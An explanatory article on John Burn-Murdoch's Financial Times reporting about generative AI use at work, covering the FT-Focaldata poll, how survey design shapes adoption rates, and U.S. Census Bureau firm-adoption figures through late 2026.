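# John Burn-Murdoch on how widely generative AI is used by workers and firms

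## Who John Burn-Murdoch is and what "AI adoption" can mean

John Burn-Murdoch is the chief data reporter of the Financial Times (FT), the London business newspaper. Since 2023 he has written often about generative AI, software that produces text, code, images or other content; chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known form. Much of this work relies on data about how many workers and firms use the software, which ones do, and what they gain from it. Estimates of use vary widely. For the United States in late 2025, surveys put adoption anywhere from under a fifth to more than three-quarters, depending on what they measured.

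His weekly column, Data Points, uses statistics and graphics to cover the economy, politics, social issues and climate change, according to the biography accompanying his Hidden Forces podcast interview, *Who Wins and Who Loses in the AI Economy*. He won Specialist Journalist of the Year at the British Journalism Awards in 2022, and Cardiff Metropolitan University gave him an honorary doctorate for work that included his charts of the pandemic.

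In October 2025 he and Sarah O'Connor, the FT's employment columnist, launched The AI Shift, a weekly newsletter on AI and work for the paper's premium subscribers. Roush (2025), in *FT is launching an AI newsletter*, reported the launch on 23 October. The two had shared an Orwell Prize in 2018 for a story about globalisation and small towns. In the announcement, which also appears in InPublishing's *FT launches new weekly newsletter*, Burn-Murdoch said that people on both sides of the debate over AI and jobs were making strong claims, and that he relished the challenge of "guiding readers to the signal amongst the noise". The two sign their passages separately, as "John" and "Sarah", and do not always agree, so a view in the newsletter belongs to whoever signed it.

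### His writing on AI

His pieces on AI and work, in date order, include the following.

- 10 November 2023: a column on online freelancers. Slashdot's *Generative AI Already Taking White Collar Jobs and Wages* reproduced its opening, on a US study of copywriters and graphic designers. Within months of ChatGPT's launch they were getting fewer jobs on the big freelancing platforms, and their earnings had fallen more steeply still. Burn-Murdoch ended with advice: treat the tools as an extension of yourself, and check what they produce as you would your own work.
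- 24 July 2025: *Is AI killing graduate jobs*, an analysis with Clara Murray and two other colleagues, which the Institute for the Future of Work lists in a bibliography. FlowingData (2025), a blog on data graphics, summarised the finding: among people entering work, the expected link between a job's exposure to generative AI and changes in the workforce had not yet appeared.
- Between October 2025 and April 2026: *Will AI make it harder for non-graduates to climb the jobs ladder?*, an edition of The AI Shift on the jobs through which people without degrees reach white-collar work.
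- April 2026: *High earners race ahead on AI as workplace divide widens*, a news story on the first poll of US and UK workers in a monthly series that the FT runs with the research firm Focaldata. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Which workers are using AI the most and best?* (2026), credits it to Madhumita Murgia, the FT's AI editor, and Burn-Murdoch. He and O'Connor went through the same poll in an edition of The AI Shift, *Will AI widen inequality between workers?*
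- April 2026: *What the AI 'jobpocalypse' narrative misses*, a column on why a technology's abilities are a poor guide to its effect on employment.
- May 2026: *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?*, an edition of The AI Shift in which he put the boost to his own output at about 25 per cent.
- May 2026: *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame for weak junior hiring?*, a column that offers a rival explanation for a trend many people attribute to AI.
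- June 2026: *How much value is AI really creating?*, a Data Points column on the distance between faster work and useful results.
- About June 2026: *How AI has de-skilled translation*, an edition of The AI Shift on a specialist job that has become fragmented and routine.

This list covers jobs more than use, but his argument about jobs explains why use needs measuring. Many forecasts of AI's effect on employment start from "exposure", an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks the software could perform. In the "jobpocalypse" column, Burn-Murdoch calls exposure a useful starting point but an ambiguous signal. Software has made web developers far more productive since the 1990s, yet their numbers grew because demand for software grew even faster. Spreadsheets wiped out bookkeeping clerk jobs while increasing the number of accountants and financial analysts. AI systems now often outperform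 radiologists, but regulation and insurance rules in effect prohibit fully automated radiology. He concludes that the occupations most exposed to AI have so far been as likely to grow as to shrink. The Hidden Forces interview also discussed a fall in entry-level hiring that began before the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

Exposure describes what AI could do in a job, but finding out whether anyone uses it for those tasks requires asking people.

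### Four choices behind an adoption figure

An adoption rate is the share of a particular group that reports using AI within a particular period. It depends on whom the survey counts, what period it covers, which purposes it includes, and how much use qualifies. Newspaper headlines usually omit most of these details, but readers need them to compare two figures.

The choice of whom to count can change estimates of AI adoption the most. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, compares three American surveys. In the Census Bureau's survey, about 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025. In a survey of workers, about 41 per cent said they were using generative AI for work in November. The third survey, of senior executives, was used to estimate that 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI, according to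 a report on the note by TechInformed, a technology news site.

A hypothetical example shows how such figures can all be right. Of ten firms, one has 910 employees and uses AI, while the other nine have 10 employees each and do not. The firm rate is 10 per cent, because one firm in ten has adopted AI. The employment-weighted rate is the share of all employees who work at adopting firms, which here is 910 out of 1,000, or 91 per cent. Neither rate measures how many people use AI. If the large firm has given the software only to a team of 50, the share of workers who use it is 5 per cent. If instead the nine small firms used AI and the large one did not, the firm rate would be 90 per cent and the employment-weighted rate 9 per cent.

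Allen's figures show a similar gap between the unweighted share of firms that have adopted AI, 18 per cent, and the share of people who work at such firms, 78 per cent. His share of workers who use AI, 41 per cent, lies between those two, whereas in the invented case it lies below both. Weighting does not explain the whole spread, because the surveys also ask different people different questions. TechInformed lists the Fed's other explanations, including how the question is framed, how much AI has to matter before a respondent mentions it, and what each respondent can know.

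People do confuse these rates in print. In November 2025 The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom* described an estimate from the Census Bureau's survey of firms as "the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI". Workplace Insight's *AI adoption slows in workplaces despite hype and massive investment* then gave the figure, around 11 per cent, as the proportion of employees using AI at work. It was actually the share of employment at firms that reported using AI.

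If two surveys define AI use in the same way and cover the same workforce, the share of workers who use AI cannot exceed the employment-weighted rate, because that rate counts everyone at a firm where anybody uses AI. Yet the worker survey in Allen's note gives 41 per cent for November 2025, nearly four times The Economist's figure for about the same date. Some of the difference may come from people left out of employer surveys, such as the self-employed. Most of it has to come from what the questions covered, or from managers who did not know their staff were using AI.

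The period over which use is counted matters nearly as much. In autumn 2025 Gallup surveyed more than 22,000 employed American adults. According to TechSpot's *Use of AI in the workplace triples in two years*, about 12 per cent used AI every day, nearly a quarter used it at least several times a week, and almost half used it at least a few times a year. The rate therefore varies about fourfold within this one survey, depending on how often someone must use AI to be counted. British figures are also lower when only daily use counts. In YouGov's *One in three workers in Britain say they are using AI*, 35 per cent of those who used AI at work said they did so daily, or roughly 12 per cent of all workers.

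The purpose of the use is easier to overlook. From September 2023 to October 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services", according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. The Bureau describes the survey as biweekly and nationally representative in *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). A baker who used a chatbot only to draft a letter to the bakery's landlord could honestly answer no, because the chatbot did not help make bread. The St. Louis Fed economists think differences in measurement explain most of the disagreement between surveys.

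A narrow question still has merits. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a page that tracks many of these surveys, suggests that AI use in production could be a more reliable sign of economic value than individuals' reports that they use the tools. Surveys of individuals tend to count more kinds of use. The lab reports that 62 per cent of Americans had adopted generative AI for personal or work use by May 2026, while the higher estimates for work alone were still approaching 50 per cent.

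Many surveys also set no minimum amount of use, so any firm or worker that answers yes counts as an adopter. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 per cent of firms actively used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week. A yes-or-no question can put a firm whose finance director consults a chatbot once a week in the same category as a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision.

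Economists distinguish the extensive margin (how many people or firms use something at all) from the intensive margin (how much those users use it). Once nearly every firm has somebody who uses AI, the adoption rate can barely rise, but the hours, spending and volume of work may keep multiplying. Adoption can also rise without much lasting use, if many people try a tool and few return to it. A flat adoption rate is therefore weak evidence that use has stopped growing, and a rising one does not show that the typical user has come to depend on the software.

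### How self-reports go wrong

All these figures come from workers and executives reporting their own or their firm's use of AI. Nobody checks their answers, which can be too low as well as too high.

Some people use AI without noticing. The Stanford lab warns that respondents report what they think of as generative AI, and may leave out AI embedded in other products, including spell checking and autocomplete. An office worker who has never opened a chatbot, but whose email program suggests replies, will say they don't use AI. That answer is accurate if the researcher wanted to know about chatbots, but wrong if the question was meant to cover AI of any kind. As software companies build more AI into ordinary programs, the gap between reported and actual use is likely to widen.

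Other workers notice that they are using AI but don't mention it. An employee who pastes a client's figures into a chatbot that the company has not approved has a good reason to keep quiet. *At work, a quiet AI revolution is under way* (Irish Times, 2025) discusses the risk to confidential details when workers use unapproved tools. It is hard to establish how common this is, because the workers who do it have something to hide. Their silence should distort surveys of firms more than anonymous surveys of workers, because an executive who answers for 900 people can report only the use they have heard about.

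Exaggeration has the opposite effect, and by late 2026 there were signs that employers were encouraging it. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reported that employees were lying about how much AI had helped them and felt pressure to use it even when it slowed them down. A month later Cawley (2026), in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, reported that bosses said AI had become part of staff appraisals. Cawley added that most ordinary workers did not share the bosses' view that AI had shortened the day. Surveys of managers and of their staff could therefore produce opposite results for the same office.

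Burn-Murdoch distrusts such accounts too. In the May 2026 edition of The AI Shift, he wrote that self-reported productivity gains are generally "significantly overestimated", and he cited an experiment in which software engineers felt faster with AI but were slower. His warning applies more to reports of benefit than to reports of use. A programmer who wrongly believes that AI saved her an hour still used AI, so a survey of use alone will count her correctly. Appraisals could make reports of use less reliable too, because an employee whose manager expects to see AI use has a motive to claim it.

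These errors probably vary in size from year to year, so they can distort the trend in an adoption rate as well as its level. When a company approves a chatbot, employees who had been using one secretly can admit it, and measured adoption rises even though nobody's use has changed. Pressure from managers inflates the figures further, while AI features added to a word processor without notice create use that respondents don't report. Nobody has established which effect is largest, so a change of two or three percentage points in a self-reported rate may reflect a change in what people admit or notice as easily as a change in how much they use AI.

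## How many people use AI, and which workers use it most

In the first FT-Focaldata poll, more than 60 per cent of the best-paid workers said they used AI every day, against 16 per cent of lower earners. Errors of two or three percentage points matter little when the gap is more than 40 points. Burn-Murdoch used that gap to argue that AI could increase inequality across the economy even if it reduces inequality among people who do the same job.

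### The FT-Focaldata poll

Focaldata surveyed 2,365 people in the United Kingdom between 26 February and 2 March 2026, and 1,754 in the United States between 6 and 9 March. It weighted the answers, counting some people more heavily so that each sample resembled the country's population. The Financial Times lists the weighting variables as age, gender, region, education, ethnicity, political interest and past vote, a list that omits occupation and pay. If office workers were more willing than drivers or cleaners to take part, the poll would overstate how many workers use AI, and weighting by education would correct only some of the error. The gap between pay groups is more reliable because it compares people within the sample.

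According to Focaldata, 65 per cent of workers had used AI in their job at least once, but around half used it less than once a month or never. Fewer than one in five used it daily, far below the 60 per cent rate among top earners. The best-paid group must therefore be small. If everyone else used AI daily at the lower earners' rate of 16 per cent, the best-paid group could make up at most about 9 per cent of workers without pushing the total above one in five.

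O'Connor wrote in the Financial Times newsletter that about a quarter of UK workers and almost a third of US workers use AI on any given workday. These figures are higher than the share who use AI every day because they also include people who use it only on some days. For example, if 18 workers in 100 use it every day and another 25 use it two days a week, 28 use it on an average workday.

AI use varied mainly by occupation. Among lawyers, accountants and software developers, junior and senior staff used AI at similar rates, and both used it far more than people in lower-paid jobs in the same industries. The heaviest users were people in their thirties who had been in their jobs for longer, which surprised the experts the FT consulted. Ronnie Chatterji, chief economist of OpenAI, said the pattern matched the company's observation that AI complements expertise.

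Men used AI significantly more than women in sectors from technology to education and retail. Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, told the FT that the causes remain unclear. *Who Uses AI (and How)?* (Imas, 2026), a review of adoption research, describes attitudes to AI as one possible cause. In a study of 595 Norwegian business students, women were more likely to see AI use as cheating and less likely to persist after a poor first result. Once the researchers accounted for those attitudes, the gender gap in AI use disappeared.

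Only 14 per cent of workers had received formal AI training from their employers, and a further 21 per cent had received informal guidance. The FT's news story calls corporate training the biggest driver of AI use at work. But in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of seven countries, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that workers used AI much more if their employers encouraged it and supplied the tools, and that training did not predict use. Firms that train their staff probably also buy them software and urge them to use it, so an analysis of training alone would attribute the effects of all three to training.

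In the same poll, 38 per cent of workers thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created in their own industry over the next five to ten years, and 17 per cent thought the opposite. For the economy as a whole, the figures were 51 and 18 per cent. Among UK managers, 25 per cent expected AI to reduce their staff within a year and 16 per cent expected an increase. Among US managers, 22 per cent expected a reduction and 28 per cent an increase.

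The FT and Focaldata planned to publish their tracker monthly, but by early December 2026 they appeared not to have published a second round. The tracker therefore measures AI use in early 2026 but not how it has changed since.

### Other surveys of workers

The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of about 5,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, tracks the use of generative AI over time. Bick and Blandin have run the survey since 2020. In August 2024 they and David Deming, a Harvard economist, added questions on generative AI, which they now ask every quarter. After a short definition that names ChatGPT as an example, the main question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" It doesn't specify a period or a minimum amount of use. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that the share of workers who said yes rose from 33 per cent in August 2024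 to 45 per cent in May 2026, or just over half a percentage point a month.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) weight the RPS sample by occupation as well as by demographics in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, the working paper behind that summary. This gives the RPS one clear advantage over the FT poll, but its respondents still come from a commercial panel of volunteers, who may be more comfortable with new software than other people in the same jobs.

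In January and February 2026 the economists asked about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries the same question. The rate of AI use was 43 per cent in the United States, 36 per cent in the United Kingdom and 26 per cent in Italy. The UK also trailed the US in the FT poll a month later. Differences in the mix of workers, industries and firms accounted for 55 per cent of the average gap between the US and the European countries. Together with employers' encouragement, they accounted for nearly all of it, although firms may also encourage AI because their staff already want it.

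Two other American polls measured how often workers used AI. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reported Gallup's second-quarter results. The polling company Ipsos surveyed workers in June for the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative.

| Survey | Workers and date | Use counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Focaldata (Focaldata) | UK and US, February–March 2026 | At least once in the job | 65% |
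| FT-Focaldata (Focaldata) | UK and US, February–March 2026 | Daily | Under 20% |
| RPS (Equitable Growth) | US, May 2026 | For the job, no period set | 45% |
| Seven-country survey (Bick and colleagues) | UK, January–February 2026 | For the job, no period set | 36% |
| YouGov | Britain | For the current job, no period set | 32% |
| Gallup (Semafor) | US, April–June 2026 | In the job, any frequency | 52% |
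| Gallup (Semafor) | US, April–June 2026 | Daily | 15% |
| Ipsos for Groundwork | US, June 2026 | At least weekly | About 30% |

The two British rates are close, and so are the two American rates for use of any frequency, but estimates of daily use differ more. A poll for the broadcaster CNBC by SurveyMonkey (2026) found that 29 per cent of workers used AI daily in August, almost double Gallup's figure for the spring. Daily use could hardly have grown that much over one summer, so most of the difference probably comes from whom each company reached and how it worded the question.

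The Ipsos poll supports the FT's finding on pay and used a stronger sampling method. Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact* (2026) describes a probability sample of 1,533 people, chosen at random instead of from volunteers. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) reports that half of workers without a degree who earned less than $50,000 never used AI at work, while 80 per cent of graduates used it at least occasionally. Among white-collar workers, 54 per cent used it at least monthly, compared with 21 per cent of blue-collar workers.

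Many of the people these surveys count as users do little with AI. In Britain, 60 per cent of those who told YouGov they used AI at work said it did "very little" of their job, and only 6 per cent said it did most or all. Eleven per cent of users admitted using AI tools that their employer discouraged or banned.

### Use among the public

Some people use AI only outside work. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) describes a survey that the research group ran with Ipsos on 3–5 March 2026, days before the American part of the FT poll. Half of a random sample of 2,021 American adults had used AI in the past week. Among users with jobs, half used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. That share was 38 per cent among those on free versions and 76 per cent among those whose employer paid for a subscription. These figures are not workplace adoption rates, because they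 leave out employed people who had not used AI that week and do not count those who used it a little for work but mostly for personal tasks.

About half of adults in other rich countries now use generative AI too. *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), a study for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, found that roughly half the population used it weekly across nine countries, including the US, the UK, France and Japan. The institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) had put weekly use at 34 per cent, up from 18 per cent in 2024. The 2026 survey added three countries, but that probably had little effect on the trend. The share using AI to get news, for example, was 9 per cent in the original six countries and 8 per cent in all nine.

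Most of this use is simple. *How people use AI in 2026* (Alexander, 2026) quotes the report's finding that 38 per cent of people had used AI to get information in the past week, up from 24 per cent in 2025 and 11 per cent in 2024. Only 14 per cent had used an AI agent for a real task, and 18 per cent had access to a paid version. More people (57 per cent) had seen or used AI answers in search engines such as Google than had actively used a separate AI tool.

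Much of the growth seems to have come from use outside work. Work accounted for 47 per cent of ChatGPT messages in mid-2024 but 27 per cent later, according to an FT data feature summarised in Tom's Hardware's *AI adoption far outpaces that of the early Internet*. Tom's Hardware credits the feature to the newspaper rather than to a particular writer. ChatGPT reached nearly 800 million users in three years, while the internet took about 13. The comparison favours ChatGPT because its users already had computers, phones and internet connections.

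### Inequality within and between occupations

The FT poll suggested that AI could widen inequality, but in experiments AI often helps weaker workers most. In The AI Shift, Burn-Murdoch argued that both can be true because the experiments compare people in the same occupation, while the poll covers the whole economy.

Burn-Murdoch starts from experiments in which AI improved the speed and quality of work more for weaker call-centre workers, writers and management consultants than for their stronger colleagues. In one such study of 5,172 customer-support agents, according to Imas, average productivity rose by 15 per cent, but the less experienced agents gained 30 to 35 per cent and the top fifth gained almost nothing. Burn-Murdoch points out that anyone who applies these results to the economy is in effect assuming that everyone uses AI, when people in better-paid occupations use it more.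 If AI also increases what many knowledge workers can do and erodes more routine jobs, he adds, it can narrow the gaps among consultants and among call-centre workers while widening the gap between the two occupations.

As a hypothetical example, suppose weaker consultants produce work worth £40 an hour and stronger ones £60, while weaker call-centre workers produce £10 an hour and stronger ones £15. Suppose also that half of each workforce is weaker, and that AI raises a weaker user's output by 30 per cent and a stronger user's by 5 per cent.

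| Average output per hour | Nobody uses AI | Everyone uses AI | 80% of consultants and 20% of call-centre workers use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker consultants | £40.00 | £52.00 | £49.60 |
| Stronger consultants | £60.00 | £63.00 | £62.40 |
| Weaker call-centre workers | £10.00 | £13.00 | £10.60 |
| Stronger call-centre workers | £15.00 | £15.75 | £15.15 |
| Consultants' average as a multiple of the call centre's | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.35 |

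When use is uneven, the stronger consultants' lead over the weaker ones falls from 50 to 26 per cent, and the stronger call-centre workers' lead falls from 50 to 43 per cent. Consultants' average output rises from 4 to 4.35 times that of call-centre workers. Uneven use is enough to narrow the gaps within each occupation and widen the gap between them, even if AI eliminates no routine jobs.

The example assumes that weaker and stronger workers in the same occupation are equally likely to use AI. If only the stronger consultants used it, their lead would grow to almost 58 per cent. The FT's finding that junior and senior staff use AI at similar rates is some evidence for the assumption, but junior staff are not necessarily weaker at their jobs.

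The most detailed evidence comes from the RPS, in which Bick and his co-authors show workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and ask which they perform and which of those they regularly use AI for. Use ranged from 87 per cent of computer research scientists to 5 per cent of animal caretakers, but Bick and his colleagues also found large differences among people who do very similar work. Only one occupation in six had a usage rate above 70 per cent, and no task did. Age, education and sex explained little of the variation between individuals. Experience with AI seemed to matter more, as people who had used it for at least six months used it for more of their tasks.

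AI use does not simply follow pay or office work either. Equitable Growth reports that 49 per cent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, but only 17 per cent of medical secretaries do. A common forecast based on exposure to AI had put the secretaries at 61 per cent. Rules on patient records may be limiting their use.

Experiments do not always find that AI helps weaker workers most, either. Imas describes one in which researchers gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser and let them choose what to ask. The stronger businesses' revenue rose by more than 15 per cent, while the weaker ones did about 8 per cent worse, apparently because their owners asked about harder problems. The equalising effect may therefore depend on someone else choosing a task that AI does well. This makes Burn-Murdoch's claim that gaps narrow within occupations less secure than his claim that they widen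 between them.

In the same edition of The AI Shift, O'Connor questioned whether heavy use brings large gains. She wrote that senior software developers were now producing more with AI agents, but that there was no solid evidence yet of gains in other jobs. She also noted that Sullivan & Cromwell, an elite American law firm, had just told a court that one of its filings contained AI "hallucinations", or invented material. If AI added nothing to the consultants' output in the example, their heavier use would not widen the gap, so the argument depends on how far measured productivity has risen.

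Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, expects the gap to close. He told the Financial Times that computer use was similarly unequal at first and evened out as it spread, though he would worry if AI use took a decade or two to even out. In the invented example, equal use would return the ratio between the two occupations to its original 4. The RPS results partly support his view, since people who learn to use AI for one task tend to extend it to others. But Imas, reviewing evidence up to February 2026, saw little sign that the countries and regions with low use were catching up. He contrasts "catch-up", in which better tools and training spread the benefits, with "lock-in", in which early users build on their lead. Further rounds of the FT poll could help show which is happening among workers.

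Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the FT that AI might be more likely to eventually replace the workers who use it most. Her research considers a future in which AI takes over much of the work that people can do remotely, and workers move to jobs that require their physical presence. Consultants' pay could then fall, narrowing the gap between them and call-centre workers. Focaldata similarly thinks that the jobs of junior staff in consultancy, finance and law may be at acute risk. Such an outcome would contradict Burn-Murdoch's prediction of a wider gap, but not his reasoning, which was conditional on AI adding to knowledge work.

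### Why coders and writers feel differently about AI

Attitudes to AI also differed sharply between occupations that use it. Burn-Murdoch found that people whose jobs involve writing code, mainly developers and analysts, were among the most positive about AI at work. Professional writers, including translators, editors and copywriters, were more negative than every other professional group, blue-collar workers and people who did not use AI.

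He suggested that the difference comes from what each task means to the person doing it. For a developer or analyst, writing code has usually been a laborious step between an idea and a finished product, so AI removes a dull part of the job and leaves more time for ideas. For a writer, the text is the product and a source of pride, and writing it is often how they think. He wrote that automating this would leave little of the job.

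Burn-Murdoch offered this as a possibility, and the poll cannot confirm it. Writers may also dislike AI because it has cost them money, as he suggested in a 2023 column on freelancers. Fear for their earnings could lead them to give the same answers as wounded pride would. Comparing writers on secure salaries with freelancers who compete for each job could help separate the two explanations, but a poll of about 4,000 workers is unlikely to include enough of either group.

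## How many firms use AI, and whether growth has stalled

In the autumn of 2026, 25 per cent of American employers said in the Census Bureau's BTOS that they used AI, up from about 17 per cent a year earlier. Yet in November 2025 The Economist had cited the survey as evidence that adoption was stalling and that the largest firms were using AI less. Burn-Murdoch does not appear to have commented publicly on the survey or the supposed slowdown, so the interpretations below are not his.

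### How the Census Bureau counts firms

Each year the U.S. Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and divides it into six panels, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It contacts one panel of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business is surveyed once every 12 weeks. The sample covers businesses with employees, but not farms, government bodies or religious organisations. Participation is voluntary, and Allen reports that about 20,000 businesses, or roughly one in ten, answered each survey at the end of 2025. The Bureau gives more weight to answers from the states, industries and sizes of firm that respond least, but this doesn't correct for any tendency of firms that use AI to answer more often than similar firms that don't.

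On 17 November 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used "in producing goods or services" to AI used "in any of its business functions". *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) compares these two wordings and reports a third. Since 19 October 2026 the Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI, because an executive order renamed the technology. The series therefore has two breaks, where a change of question makes earlier and later figures hard to compare.

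The first figure in the table below comes from Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, an American think-tank, gives the next two. The rest come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page where the consultancy Kent Applied tabulates each new result.

| Period | Question | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
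| Early 2024 | Producing goods or services | 4.6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to 19 April 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| Two weeks to 12 July 2026 | Any business function | 21.5% |
| Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to 18 October 2026 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 24.2% |
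| Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

The jump from 10 to 17.3 per cent in late 2025 came almost entirely from the new survey question. Under the old question, the rate had been rising by about 4.4 percentage points a year, according to a trend Poleg fitted in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*. A government shutdown interrupted the survey for six weeks before the question changed, but at that pace six weeks would add only about half a point.

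The other seven or so points came mostly from firms that already used AI but had not counted it as part of production. When the Bureau interviewed people about the old question, some first answered no and then described using AI for hiring or accounting. Ara Kharazian quotes the Bureau's account of those interviews in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, published by Ramp, the American corporate card and expense management company where he is lead economist. Allen found that the measured rate rose by 159 per cent in manufacturing but by only 47 per cent in professional services. That makes sense if many manufacturers use AI in the office and not on the production line.

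Even the new question may miss many firms that use AI. The St. Louis Fed compared the BTOS with the European Union's survey, in which firms say whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies. About five times as many European firms used AI for any purpose as used it in production. If the same ratio held in the United States, 34 per cent of American firms would have been using AI in early 2025, twice the rate measured with the new question that November. The bank's economists suspect that a list of specific technologies reminds respondents of uses that a general question does not.

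The "Super Intelligence" wording seems to have had less effect on the adoption rate. But IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reported that 13.9 per cent of firms were unsure whether they used AI, up from the 10 to 11 per cent that Allen gives for late 2025. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase, and AI features in ordinary office software could also leave more respondents unsure.

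### The case for a plateau

The Economist based its argument on four sources that measured AI use in different ways. In the BTOS, adoption had fallen sharply among firms with more than 250 employees. The newspaper estimated that the employment-weighted rate had dropped by a percentage point to 11 per cent. Apollo Global Management, an investment firm, had published a similar chart in September 2025. Willison recreated it and found that the six-survey average for large firms peaked at around 14 per cent in July and fell to about 12 per cent in August.

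Surveys of workers also seemed to show that growth had stalled. Jon Hartley of Stanford University and his colleagues found that 46 per cent of Americans used generative AI at work in June 2025, but only 37 per cent in September. In the tracker run by Alexander Bick and his colleagues, 12.1 per cent of working-age adults used it daily at work in August 2024 and 12.6 per cent a year later. Ramp's payment records showed adoption rising sharply to 40 per cent of American firms in early 2025 and then levelling off. A badly worded question could distort any one of these sources, but it would not explain why all four suggested a stall.

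The Economist also suggested reasons why firms might be losing interest. In a poll of executives by Deloitte and researchers in Hong Kong, 45 per cent said returns from AI had fallen short of their expectations, and 10 per cent said returns had exceeded them. Goldman Sachs's index of companies that stood to gain most from using AI had begun to trail the stock market. Dayforce, a software company, found that 87 per cent of executives used AI at work, compared with 57 per cent of managers and 27 per cent of other employees. The Economist speculated that middle managers might set up AI projects to please their superiors and quietly wind them down later.

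The newspaper said the pause might be temporary. Economic uncertainty could have led firms to put off investing, and the spread of home computers in America had slowed in the late 1980s before speeding up again in the 1990s. But technology companies were planning to spend $5 trillion on infrastructure by 2030. JPMorgan Chase estimated that they would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to justify that spending, 13 times what they were earning from AI. Most of the money would have to come from businesses, so a retreat by the largest ones would be serious.

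### Testing the slowdown

The evidence on large firms was weaker than it looked because it came from few responses. Allen reports that firms with at least 250 employees provide only 2.2 per cent of BTOS responses, or about 440 of the 20,000 in each survey. If 13 per cent of such firms use AI, a random sample of 440 would give an estimate within about 2.6 percentage points of that rate nine times out of ten. Weighting usually increases the error. These firms also employ 56 per cent of workers, so their few responses dominate any employment-weighted estimate. Unless The Economist averaged several surveys, the one-point fall it reported could easily have been due to chance.

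Apollo's chart is harder to dismiss as sampling noise, because averaging six surveys cuts the margin of error to about one point. But the Bureau replaced its entire sample on 14 July 2025, just as the decline began, so some of the fall may be due to different large firms answering the questions.

The figures were also older than they seemed. The shutdown delayed publication from 9 October to 20 November, so firms had answered by early October. They had also answered the old question, under which a bank that had stopped using AI in one of its products but started using it to screen job applicants would have counted as abandoning AI.

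Adoption among large firms looked very different under the broader question. By February 2026 about 30 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, according to Willison's six-survey averages, and by October the figure was 40.7 per cent. The rate was 33.5 per cent for firms with 100 to 249 employees, 21.1 per cent for those with five to nine and 23.3 per cent for those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, uses a special set of questions that the Bureau added to the survey from November 2025. It puts adoption at 18 per cent of firms, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by employment, which is nearly three times The Economist's estimate.

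AI use rose later among smaller firms. The U.S. Census Bureau found no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, but Willison's averages for them had risen by October. Growth in the national rate also sped up, with a rise of 2.5 points in the 22 weeks to 19 April and 4.8 points in the next 24. Another change of sample is unlikely to explain the faster growth, because the rate barely moved when the Bureau retired the old sample in late July.

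Goldschlag reports that in November 2025 firms expected the national rate of AI use to rise by about four percentage points within six months, and it rose by 3.3. He also found that firms had correctly predicted faster growth in early 2025.

The worker surveys were also weak evidence of a plateau. *A Questionable A.I. Plateau*, a blogger's response to The Economist, went back to the newspaper's sources and found that Bick's online dashboard put daily use at work at 13.8 per cent, not 12.6, and showed the share of people using AI at least once a week rising from 36.1 to 46.9 per cent over the same year. Allen reports that use at work then grew faster between August and November 2025 than in any earlier quarter of that survey. Only Hartley's survey showed a decline among workers, and taken literally, it would mean that one in five users gave up AI over a single summer.

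Adoption did still slow in 2025. Allen found that growth in the BTOS rate weakened around the second quarter in most of the large industries he examined, although not in finance. Ramp described the increase in December 2025 as its biggest since April, which implies smaller increases in between. The evidence therefore supports a lull of several months, followed by faster growth. The Economist was right about the slowdown, but the decline in AI use among large firms was probably an artefact of the data.

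### What Ramp's payment records add

Ramp's AI index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and measures adoption from its customers' purchases rather than from survey answers. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), a business counts as an adopter if it pays for an AI product or service during the month. By this measure, adoption rose from 46.6 per cent in December 2025 to 50.4 per cent in March 2026 and 55.9 per cent in September.

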